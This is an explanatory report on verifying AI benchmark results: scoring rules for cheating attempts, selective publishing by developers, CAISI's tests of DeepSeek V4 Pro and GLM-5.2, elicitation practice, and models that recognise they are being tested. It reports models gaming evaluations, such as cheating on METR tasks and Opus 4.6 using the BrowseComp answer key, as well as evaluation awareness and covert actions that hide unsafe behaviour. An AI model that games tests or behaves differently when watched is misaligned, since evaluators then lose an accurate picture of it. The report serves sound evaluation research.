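Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something different about how the model would have done without it. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 30 involve cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives a success rate of 40% and assumes that the model would have failed all of them. Counting them as successes gives 70% and assumes that it would have succeeded at all of them. Discarding them gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, and assumes that it would have succeeded at the same rate as on the other attempts.

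The best solution is to close the loophole and run those attempts again. If two thirds then succeed, as happened with the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, the rate is 60%. The spread for GPT-5.6 Sol is much wider than in this example because a long horizon depends on only a few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of those tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgment is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak because the scores came from the developer and a trend can't reveal a sudden jump. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison holds only under METR's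 standard rule.

In a case like this, an evaluator should publish all the estimates with their intervals, name the rule it normally uses, and say that the measurement failed if the estimates are this far apart, as METR did. Readers would also benefit from the number of affected attempts at each task length, the exact rules the model received, and an estimate of how much cheating the reviewers missed. The rules matter because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Undetected cheating still counts as success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

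The evaluator should also disclose who could change the report. METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, but that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Keeps answers out of training data and off the web | Few outsiders can find errors in the tasks |
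| Refreshed tasks | Replaces leaked or faulty tasks | New errors, and scores no longer comparable with old ones |
| Reading transcripts | Finds lookups, exploits and some faulty tests | Rarely reveals what a model memorised |
| Retiring the benchmark | Stops people relying on a misleading score | Needs a replacement, which may be no better |

Private benchmarks can still contain errors. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, although all but a few are private. Privacy can also be partial, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Public benchmarks have a longer-lasting problem. *TensorBench* (2026) points out that task descriptions and successful answers can enter the training data of later models.

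METR updated its tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, such as designing an AI evaluation for METR's staff to score. A human judge is harder to exploit than a test suite but costs far more.

Repairing old tasks also takes a lot of work. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks. Whenever they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its reference fix had to solve the task using only the new text. Dan and colleagues also cut off the agents' internet access and graded each answer in a fresh copy of the environment, so that an agent could not affect its grade by tampering with the software in its own copy. These measures prevent copying during the test, but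 the tasks are still public and a model may remember them.

Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, because programmers and security researchers look things up in their normal work. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it now runs coding tests offline but allows software installation and some approved sites in cybersecurity tests. It still has several language models review transcripts, and gives them the intended solution so that they can spot unusual routes to success. Transcript review works best as a supplement to secure tests, and AISI expects that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

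A benchmark that can no longer separate the best systems can still identify weaker ones. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%. That is a difference of two tasks out of 642, too small to show which is the better programmer. The weakest of the 11 systems scores 87.2%, so a company that wants a cheaper model can still use the benchmark to rule out poor ones.

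## What developers claim and document, and how it is checked

A developer's benchmark score can mislead because it is wrong or because it comes from the tests, settings or model version that suit the developer best. Rerunning the test can expose a wrong score. If the developer chose a favorable setup, a rerun gives the same score again, so a checker has to run tests that the developer did not pick.

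A developer can make its model look better than an equally good rival by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Suppose it compares the two models on 20 benchmarks, and each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the gap between the models has a standard error of about 4.2 points. If the developer publishes only its eight best results, its model will appear to lead by about 4 points on average, even though the developer reports each score accurately. Real models also have different strengths, which gives a developer more favorable results to choose from.

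### Rerunning the developer's test

On a simple test, developers' published scores mostly match independent results. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test, with its own runs. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch AI. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral Large's published score was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

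The comparison could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have detected an overstated score only if the developer had inflated it by at least roughly 4 to 6 points. If inflation of several points were common, though, it would have raised the average, and the eight published scores averaged only 0.7 points above Epoch AI's. The finding covers one benchmark and one model per developer, and developers have little choice in how they run GPQA Diamond because it needs no scaffold. The sample did not include the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over which there was a 10-point disagreement on the same test.

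### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Chinese open-weight models on 22 tests.

In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro comes close to the American models on many benchmarks. It scores 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and 90.1% on GPQA Diamond against 91.3%. It is rated slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a set of programming contests that DeepSeek compiled. DeepSeek also published less favorable results, such as 67.9% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.4 scores 75.1%.

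CAISI (2026) concluded from these figures that V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. In CAISI's own evaluation, the model performed at the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI committed in advance to a suite of nine benchmarks in five fields, so it could not drop tests after seeing the results.

Two of the nine are held-out tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, an agent must rewrite a working command-line program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles, and CAISI used the "semi-private" set, which only a few outside parties may have seen. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult security puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University.

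| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
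| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Combined rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and is one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It trails by 14 points on the cyber test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, none of which are in DeepSeek's report. CAISI calculated the combined rating using a method based on item response theory, which estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty together. V4 Pro's 199-point deficit means that Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task are about three times as high, so on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about one time in four.

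### Could CAISI's set-up explain the gap?

Hosting errors often lower the scores of newly released open models, so CAISI needed to show that it was running V4 Pro properly. It ran the model on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, then repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test. CAISI measured 90%, compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek claimed.

This is good evidence that the downloaded model was working, but GPQA Diamond involves no tools, so a fault in how the scaffold passes tool results to the model would not affect the score. Such a fault would be more likely to show up on SWE-bench Verified, which does use tools, and CAISI measured 74% there against DeepSeek's 80.6%. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

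The set-up seems to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than that of Opus 4.6, which scored only about 2 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table. DeepSeek used its own scaffold and allowed up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a general-purpose scaffold and a fixed budget. If the set-up also took an extra 5 points off V4 Pro's PortBench score, its real deficit there would be about 11 points instead of 16. The set-up could therefore explain part of the gap in software, but it is less likely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which has no software for the model to operate.

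### Objections to the evaluation

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks are fair or its grader sound. FrontierMath, another private benchmark, contained errors. CAISI has said it plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help. But the result doesn't depend on PortBench alone, because V4 Pro fell behind by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles the ARC Prize Foundation wrote, and on CAISI's cyber test, which draws on challenges from a public platform.

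A larger gap on private tests also doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained its model to do well on public ones. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, trails Opus 4.6 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. V4 Pro's gaps are similar, at 5 and 16 points. PortBench may separate strong models from slightly weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores are bunched together. DeepSeek's choice of tests can make its model look better without any cheating, because most public benchmarks are now too easy to show the difference between strong models.

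The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine tests that covers abstract reasoning. It therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together, and it is the test on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by the most. Another evaluator could reasonably give it less weight and find a shorter lag.

Another objection is that CAISI, as a US government body, has an interest in finding that a Chinese rival is behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying about the same. In its text, CAISI makes a milder claim than the chart suggests, that the American lead tends to be roughly eight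 months.

Organisations with no such interest have reached similar or somewhat smaller figures. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It separately finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It rates Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which came out about eight and four months earlier. DeepSeek considers Kimi K2.6 roughly equal to V4 Pro on public agent tests. In a study limited to cyber tasks, the UK's AISI puts V4 Pro and the newer GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

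CAISI's comparison also overstates DeepSeek's claim. CAISI inferred the "two months" from DeepSeek's scores, but DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trails the leading models by about 3 to 6 months. It also wrote that on its own engineers' coding tasks the model approaches Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds the stated lag broadly consistent with other estimates of the American lead, while the newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the real lag feels longer. DeepSeek's stated lag therefore differs from CAISI's finding by two to five months, not six.

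CAISI's comparison table has no column for GPT-5, the model it says V4 Pro resembles, so readers have to trust the statistical fit for the main finding. For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The choice of GPT-5.4 mini seems fair because the two models have similar combined ratings, but CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

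The combined evidence supports a lag of four to eight months. Eight months is the highest estimate from the different methods, and the impression of a two-month lag comes from tests on which the leading models are hard to tell apart.

### CAISI's later reports

The pattern partly repeats with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 41.7% on PortBench against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, a gap of about three standard errors. Opus 4.6, which is older than both Claude models, had scored 60% in the DeepSeek evaluation.

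This time the public test results also contradicted the developer's claim. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Z.ai had limited its claim to cases where the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI's budgets only roughly reproduce that condition, but the difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap on both tests. The two models were close in science and mathematics, as V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 had been.

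Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That six-month figure isn't directly comparable with the eight months for V4 Pro, because the results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning. CAISI again repeated some of the developer's tests, this time GPQA Diamond and the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

An earlier report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking shows a similar profile. In CAISI's tests, the model scored 83.8% on GPQA against GPT-5's 86.9%, but 40.0% against 73.5% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. CAISI didn't compare these results with Moonshot's claims, so they don't show whether Moonshot reported its results selectively.

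### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also choose which version of a model to submit. On LMArena, a website now called Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The announcement mentioned that an experimental chat version had earned the rating, but people could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and LMArena changed its rules. Epoch AI's runs did roughly confirm the GPQA Diamond score that Meta reported for the released model.

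*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and that a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the results they liked. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above their true level by chance. If the versions really differ, the top-rated one is also likely to be better than average, so some of its lead reflects real quality.

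LMArena replied that any developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair treatment if one company chooses to submit more than another. This reply addresses the complaint about access better than the complaint about inflated scores. New votes after release correct inflation that comes from chance, because they are independent of the earlier selection, but not inflation that comes from tuning a version to please voters, because later voters will favor it too.

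A model that voters prefer can also be weaker at other skills. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the leading models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. Both results can be right, since Arena measures which code people prefer and the assessment measures how far an agent gets unaided. The British institute's involvement also partly answers the charge that CAISI acts in its own country's interest, though Britain is a close ally of the United States.

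### The o3 score on FrontierMath

A developer and an outside tester sometimes get very different results on the same benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or much more computation, and the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released model was also a different one, tuned for chat products, and that every public version used less computation than the one it had tested.

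OpenAI's December presentation included both the higher score and a lower one, obtained with less computation, that was close to Epoch AI's later result. Most people remembered the higher score. It was reasonable evidence of what the December model could do with a lot of computation, but customers who bought access in April were buying a different product. A claim of this kind needs to name the exact version, the computing budget and the set of problems, because without them nobody can tell whether a lower score elsewhere contradicts it.

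### What the documents record

Developers who publish details about their systems do so in system cards, model cards and product manuals. A model card is usually shorter than a system card and describes a model's intended uses, training and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format. A product manual describes features and settings but rarely gives a measured success rate.

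DeepSeek's report is one of the more useful examples. It gives the temperature, the prompt templates for mathematics, the tools, the maximum number of steps and how much text the model could handle at once. DeepSeek also discloses that it left out GPT-5.4's results for one group of tests because the service failed to answer many requests. But the coding results come from an in-house scaffold, and an outsider who uses another scaffold will probably get a different score, as CAISI did.

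Developers' instructions for running a model help testers avoid underestimating it. DeepSeek warns that its model may lose its earlier reasoning in scaffolds such as Terminus, which present tool results as user messages. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for GLM-5.2, and CAISI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5% to 10% lower without it.

Documents can understate a model's abilities by leaving a subject out. Z.ai published no cyber test results for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about as good as Opus 4.6, and that it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Z.ai also left out a strength, as CAISI found that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. Developers who don't test for a dangerous ability, or don't publish the results, leave readers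 to assume that the model lacks it.

The documents usually describe the model rather than the product customers use. CAISI ran a compressed form of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that form to its users, and a check against Z.ai's published scores showed that compression had done no significant harm. The difference was larger for the American models, which CAISI tested with system-level safeguards turned off. The public versions have them on, so an ordinary customer would get less help with security work than the test scores suggest.

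Products also change after developers publish the documents. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, the model's system card remained accurate, but users could not have learned from it why their results were worse.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The researchers had added new questions and companies since 2024, so part of the fall reflects a harder test, but the scores give little sign that disclosure improved.

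*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 finished agent products. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a system card written for the agent rather than the model inside it, so a buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves will usually have to rely on a document about its model.

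Neither index measures whether the published information is true. A company could score well by disclosing in detail tests that it chose because its model does well on them. Disclosure makes such a choice easier to spot, but someone still has to run other tests.

### Advertised accuracy

Advertising claims are often less precise than benchmark scores, and customers may take them to mean more than the seller intended. Legal research tools are the best-studied case. Around 2023, chatbots became notorious for inventing court decisions, and sellers of specialised tools promised that theirs would not. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided the problem by relying on material in its Westlaw database.

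Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford, tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, a general chatbot without a legal database, did so on 43%. The specialised tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but far more often than their advertising implied.

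The LexisNexis slogan may still have been literally true, because it was about whether the linked citations exist, and a real case can be cited for an answer it doesn't support. A lawyer who relies on that answer is little better off because the case is real, and may be worse off, since a real citation looks more trustworthy than an invented one.

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study because it tested only the Practical Law tool, which was not meant for researching court decisions. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but had not received it. The company then provided access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than the Practical Law tool. The deliberately difficult questions probably raised every tool's error rate, so 17% and 33% are not estimates of how often a practising lawyer would have encountered a hallucination.

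The study is now out of date as a guide to current products. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of three other legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, against 69% for the lawyers. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the comparison gives some evidence of the field's progress but can't show whether those two companies have fixed the faults.

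In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, an independent test on general text found it was 53% accurate, barely better than chance. Workado had trained the detector's model only on academic writing.

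The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about the product's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence for them. An accurate high score on academic writing would not be enough to support a claim about text in general. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to state in the product's instructions its level of accuracy and the measure they used.

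## Direct testing and the risk of underestimating

A buyer or regulator who doubts the published figures can test the system on tasks of their own. An outsider's test tends to underestimate capability, so it should include a serious attempt to find a set-up in which the model does well.

### Preparing the test

The tester first writes down the claim that the test should support. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends stating the test's purpose and defining exactly what the test will and won't measure. For example, "The agent can handle refunds" is too vague to test, while "Without help, the agent issues the correct refund on at least 90% of requests like last month's" specifies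 which tasks to collect and what counts as success.

The tasks can come from an existing benchmark or from the tester's own work. With a benchmark, the tester should read some items and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between the candidates. New tasks avoid contamination but can have faults that nobody has noticed, so METR had people work through its best ones in full. People sometimes rely on information that the agent can't see, which makes a task harder for the agent than the human results suggest.

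Next the tester sets a budget of tokens, time, money and attempts per task. The International Network also recommends preregistration, which means writing and approving the plan and a draft report before work on the model begins. This makes it harder to adjust the claim to fit the result.

The tester then divides the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The tester uses an exploratory set of two to five tasks to try things by hand, and a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, to compare prompts, scaffolds and settings. The evaluation set, the remaining 20% to 30%, stays unseen until the final run. The International Network says that tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If a tester tries ten prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck, and the winning prompt may contain advice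 that helps only on those tasks.

These proportions make the final score imprecise when tasks are scarce. If a company has 100 tasks and keeps 24 for the final run, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. Keeping 60 would cut the margin to about 12 points but leave fewer tasks for tuning. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since tuning depends on the number of tasks rather than their share.

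During tuning, the tester records every change and its effect, including changes that didn't help. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for a baseline and a pilot study, so researchers can tell how much each technique added. The tester then fixes the model version, host, prompts, scaffold and budget, does a small trial to check that everything works, and runs the unseen tasks.

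### Sorting the failures

The final score doesn't show why the agent failed, so the tester has to read the transcripts. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) divides failures into three groups and treats each differently.

| Type of failure | Examples | What METR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and unrelated to the underlying ability | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix and rerun, or count as a success |
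| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult concept or loses track of earlier information | Try to fix it on the tuning tasks, then accept what remains |
| Trade-off: a fix for these tasks may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat as spurious, or try to fix it on the tuning tasks and accept what remains |

In a hypothetical test, an agent succeeds on 25 of 50 unseen tasks. Of the 25 failures, 5 are refusals, 4 are tool crashes, 6 are cases where the agent ran out of tokens, and 10 are reasoning errors. The tester repairs the tool, obtains a version of the agent that doesn't refuse, and reruns the 9 tasks that ended in refusals or crashes. The agent now succeeds on 6 of them, which raises its score from 50% to 62%. With a larger token budget, it also completes 3 of the 6 tasks that ran out, which raises the score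 to 68%.

The 50% is the best guide to what a customer with the original set-up would get, and the 68% is closer to the model's capability. Whether the larger budget should count depends on whether real users would pay for it. Rerunning only the failures can inflate the score, because some will succeed by chance on the second try, while lucky successes from the first run are never retested.

Separating real failures from spurious ones takes judgment. Testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat a real weakness as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. METR suggests that a failure of behaviour is spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it. One example is an agent always assuming that a person will finish the work.

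Some score patterns suggest that the test is faulty. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the environment may be crashing. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar older model to see whether the result is plausible. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* asks evaluators to run a leading model and check the logs by hand for interface errors and broken tools.

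METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its categories as informed guesses.

### How much elicitation adds

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs in a test and how well it would perform with a better set-up. METR (2024) measured part of this gap with versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The model succeeded on 5% of them before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. OpenAI's further training raised that to 30% with a similar simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step, with a second model choosing among them. The success rate reached 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

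OpenAI's further training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR may have overstated that gain because it spent only a day or two on the raw model. The 8-point gain from METR's own work may understate what was possible, since METR lacked full access to the model and left many known techniques untried. Two popular agent programs also did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so a tester's choice of agent program can accidentally lower a score.

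UK AISI says that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a paper presented as incomplete, calls this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. The unit helps testers compare techniques, but they can't convert it into points on a particular test.

Recent models gain less from a change of scaffold when both scaffolds work well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the developers' own coding agents with METR's general scaffolds. METR recalculated the results on many randomly redrawn sets of tasks to see how much they depended on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the redraws. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

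The larger gains on CORE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro came mostly from repairing a faulty test and from smaller models. A competent general scaffold probably brings out most of what a strong model can do on many tasks, but a faulty one can hide half of that ability. A tester's first hours are therefore best spent looking for faults.

Such faults occurred in METR's comparison. The scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to accept.

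### When to stop

A tester whose first six prompts failed can't know whether a seventh would have worked. Plotting the score against tokens used partly addresses this problem. At each point on the curve, METR counts every unfinished run as a failure. The agents probably needed more tokens if the curve is still rising at the end, but probably not if it has flattened.

Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the limit of 8 million tokens. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. This suggests that performance that hasn't levelled off is a reason to test again with a larger budget, but doesn't prove that the first budget was too small. In cyber tasks, however, UK AISI found that larger budgets raised success rates, so testers have to check the effect of the budget for each kind of work.

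A flat curve also covers only the set-up tested, so it doesn't show how the system would perform with a different scaffold or further training. It can flatten because agents stop before using their full budget.

METR's guidelines also include a rule for when to stop tuning. Testers can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and either dealt with all the major types of failure or dealt with the five most important and found that new types are appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. This declaration is more credible when people know that others will check it. METR recommends that another team try to beat the score, and that someone later compare the estimate with what the model turned out to do.

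For dangerous capabilities, evaluators can add a safety margin for improvements that others might make later. For example, if a model's time horizon is 10 hours and horizons double every four months, a six-month margin raises the estimate to about 28 hours. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the following six months and found that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

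This kind of margin makes sense for a regulator, because attackers may keep working on a model after the test, particularly if they can download it. It is of little use to a company choosing software, because the company can't use improvements that don't exist yet.

Further training is the strongest form of elicitation, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on what a model can do either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do a task better by its own unusual strategies than by imitating the human demonstrations used to train it. A failure after this training is better evidence of inability than a failure after prompting alone, but how much better depends on the task.

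### Safeguards on and off

A refusal is a spurious failure in a test of capability, but customers can't turn refusals off. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, and to explain why that setting suits the purpose of the test.

When UK AISI and CAISI compared American models with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on cyber tasks, they turned off the American models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

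The comparison shows that Kimi K3 is less capable, but not that it is less useful to an attacker who can use only public products, because the stronger models might refuse the same requests. The evaluation did not measure how often they would refuse. Success was also easier than in a real attack because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but the limit of 100 million tokens may have ended some attempts that a well-funded attacker would have continued.

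| Question | Configuration to test |
|---|---|
| What will our staff or customers get? | The product as sold, with safeguards on, the usual prompts and a normal budget |
| What could we get with some work? | The same product with the prompts and tools that the company would maintain |
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | One scaffold and one budget for all models, with the safeguard setting stated |
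| What could a determined attacker do with the model itself? | Safeguards off, the best available scaffold and a large budget |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Safeguards on, with testers acting as attackers |

### When a model recognises the test

Using any of these configurations means assuming that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it doesn't always. The paper claims only that features of a test can change what a model does, not that models are conscious of being tested.

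A model sometimes writes that it seems to be in an evaluation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports this in about 9% of the transcripts from one test of the model's behaviour. Anthropic also used an interpretability method, which examines a model's internal activity, to look for cases where the model recognised an evaluation without saying so. It found signs of this in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive actions in coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Reading transcripts alone therefore probably misses many cases.

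These figures record signs of recognition, not rates of sandbagging, and Anthropic did not measure whether recognition changed the scores. The direction of any effect also depends on the test. A model that deliberately underperforms makes a capability score too low. But on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key, which makes a score too high.

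In tests of harmful behaviour, a model that recognises it is being tested tends to look safer than it is. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions. The training reduced covert actions but also made the models more likely to reason about whether they were being tested. When the researchers suppressed that reasoning, covert actions increased, so at least part of the improvement depended on the models treating the situation as a test.

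Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_test − P_use

where P_test is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and P_use is how often it occurs when the same tasks look like ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model acts deceptively in 5% of test runs, and the safety limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model fails the limit although it seemed to pass.

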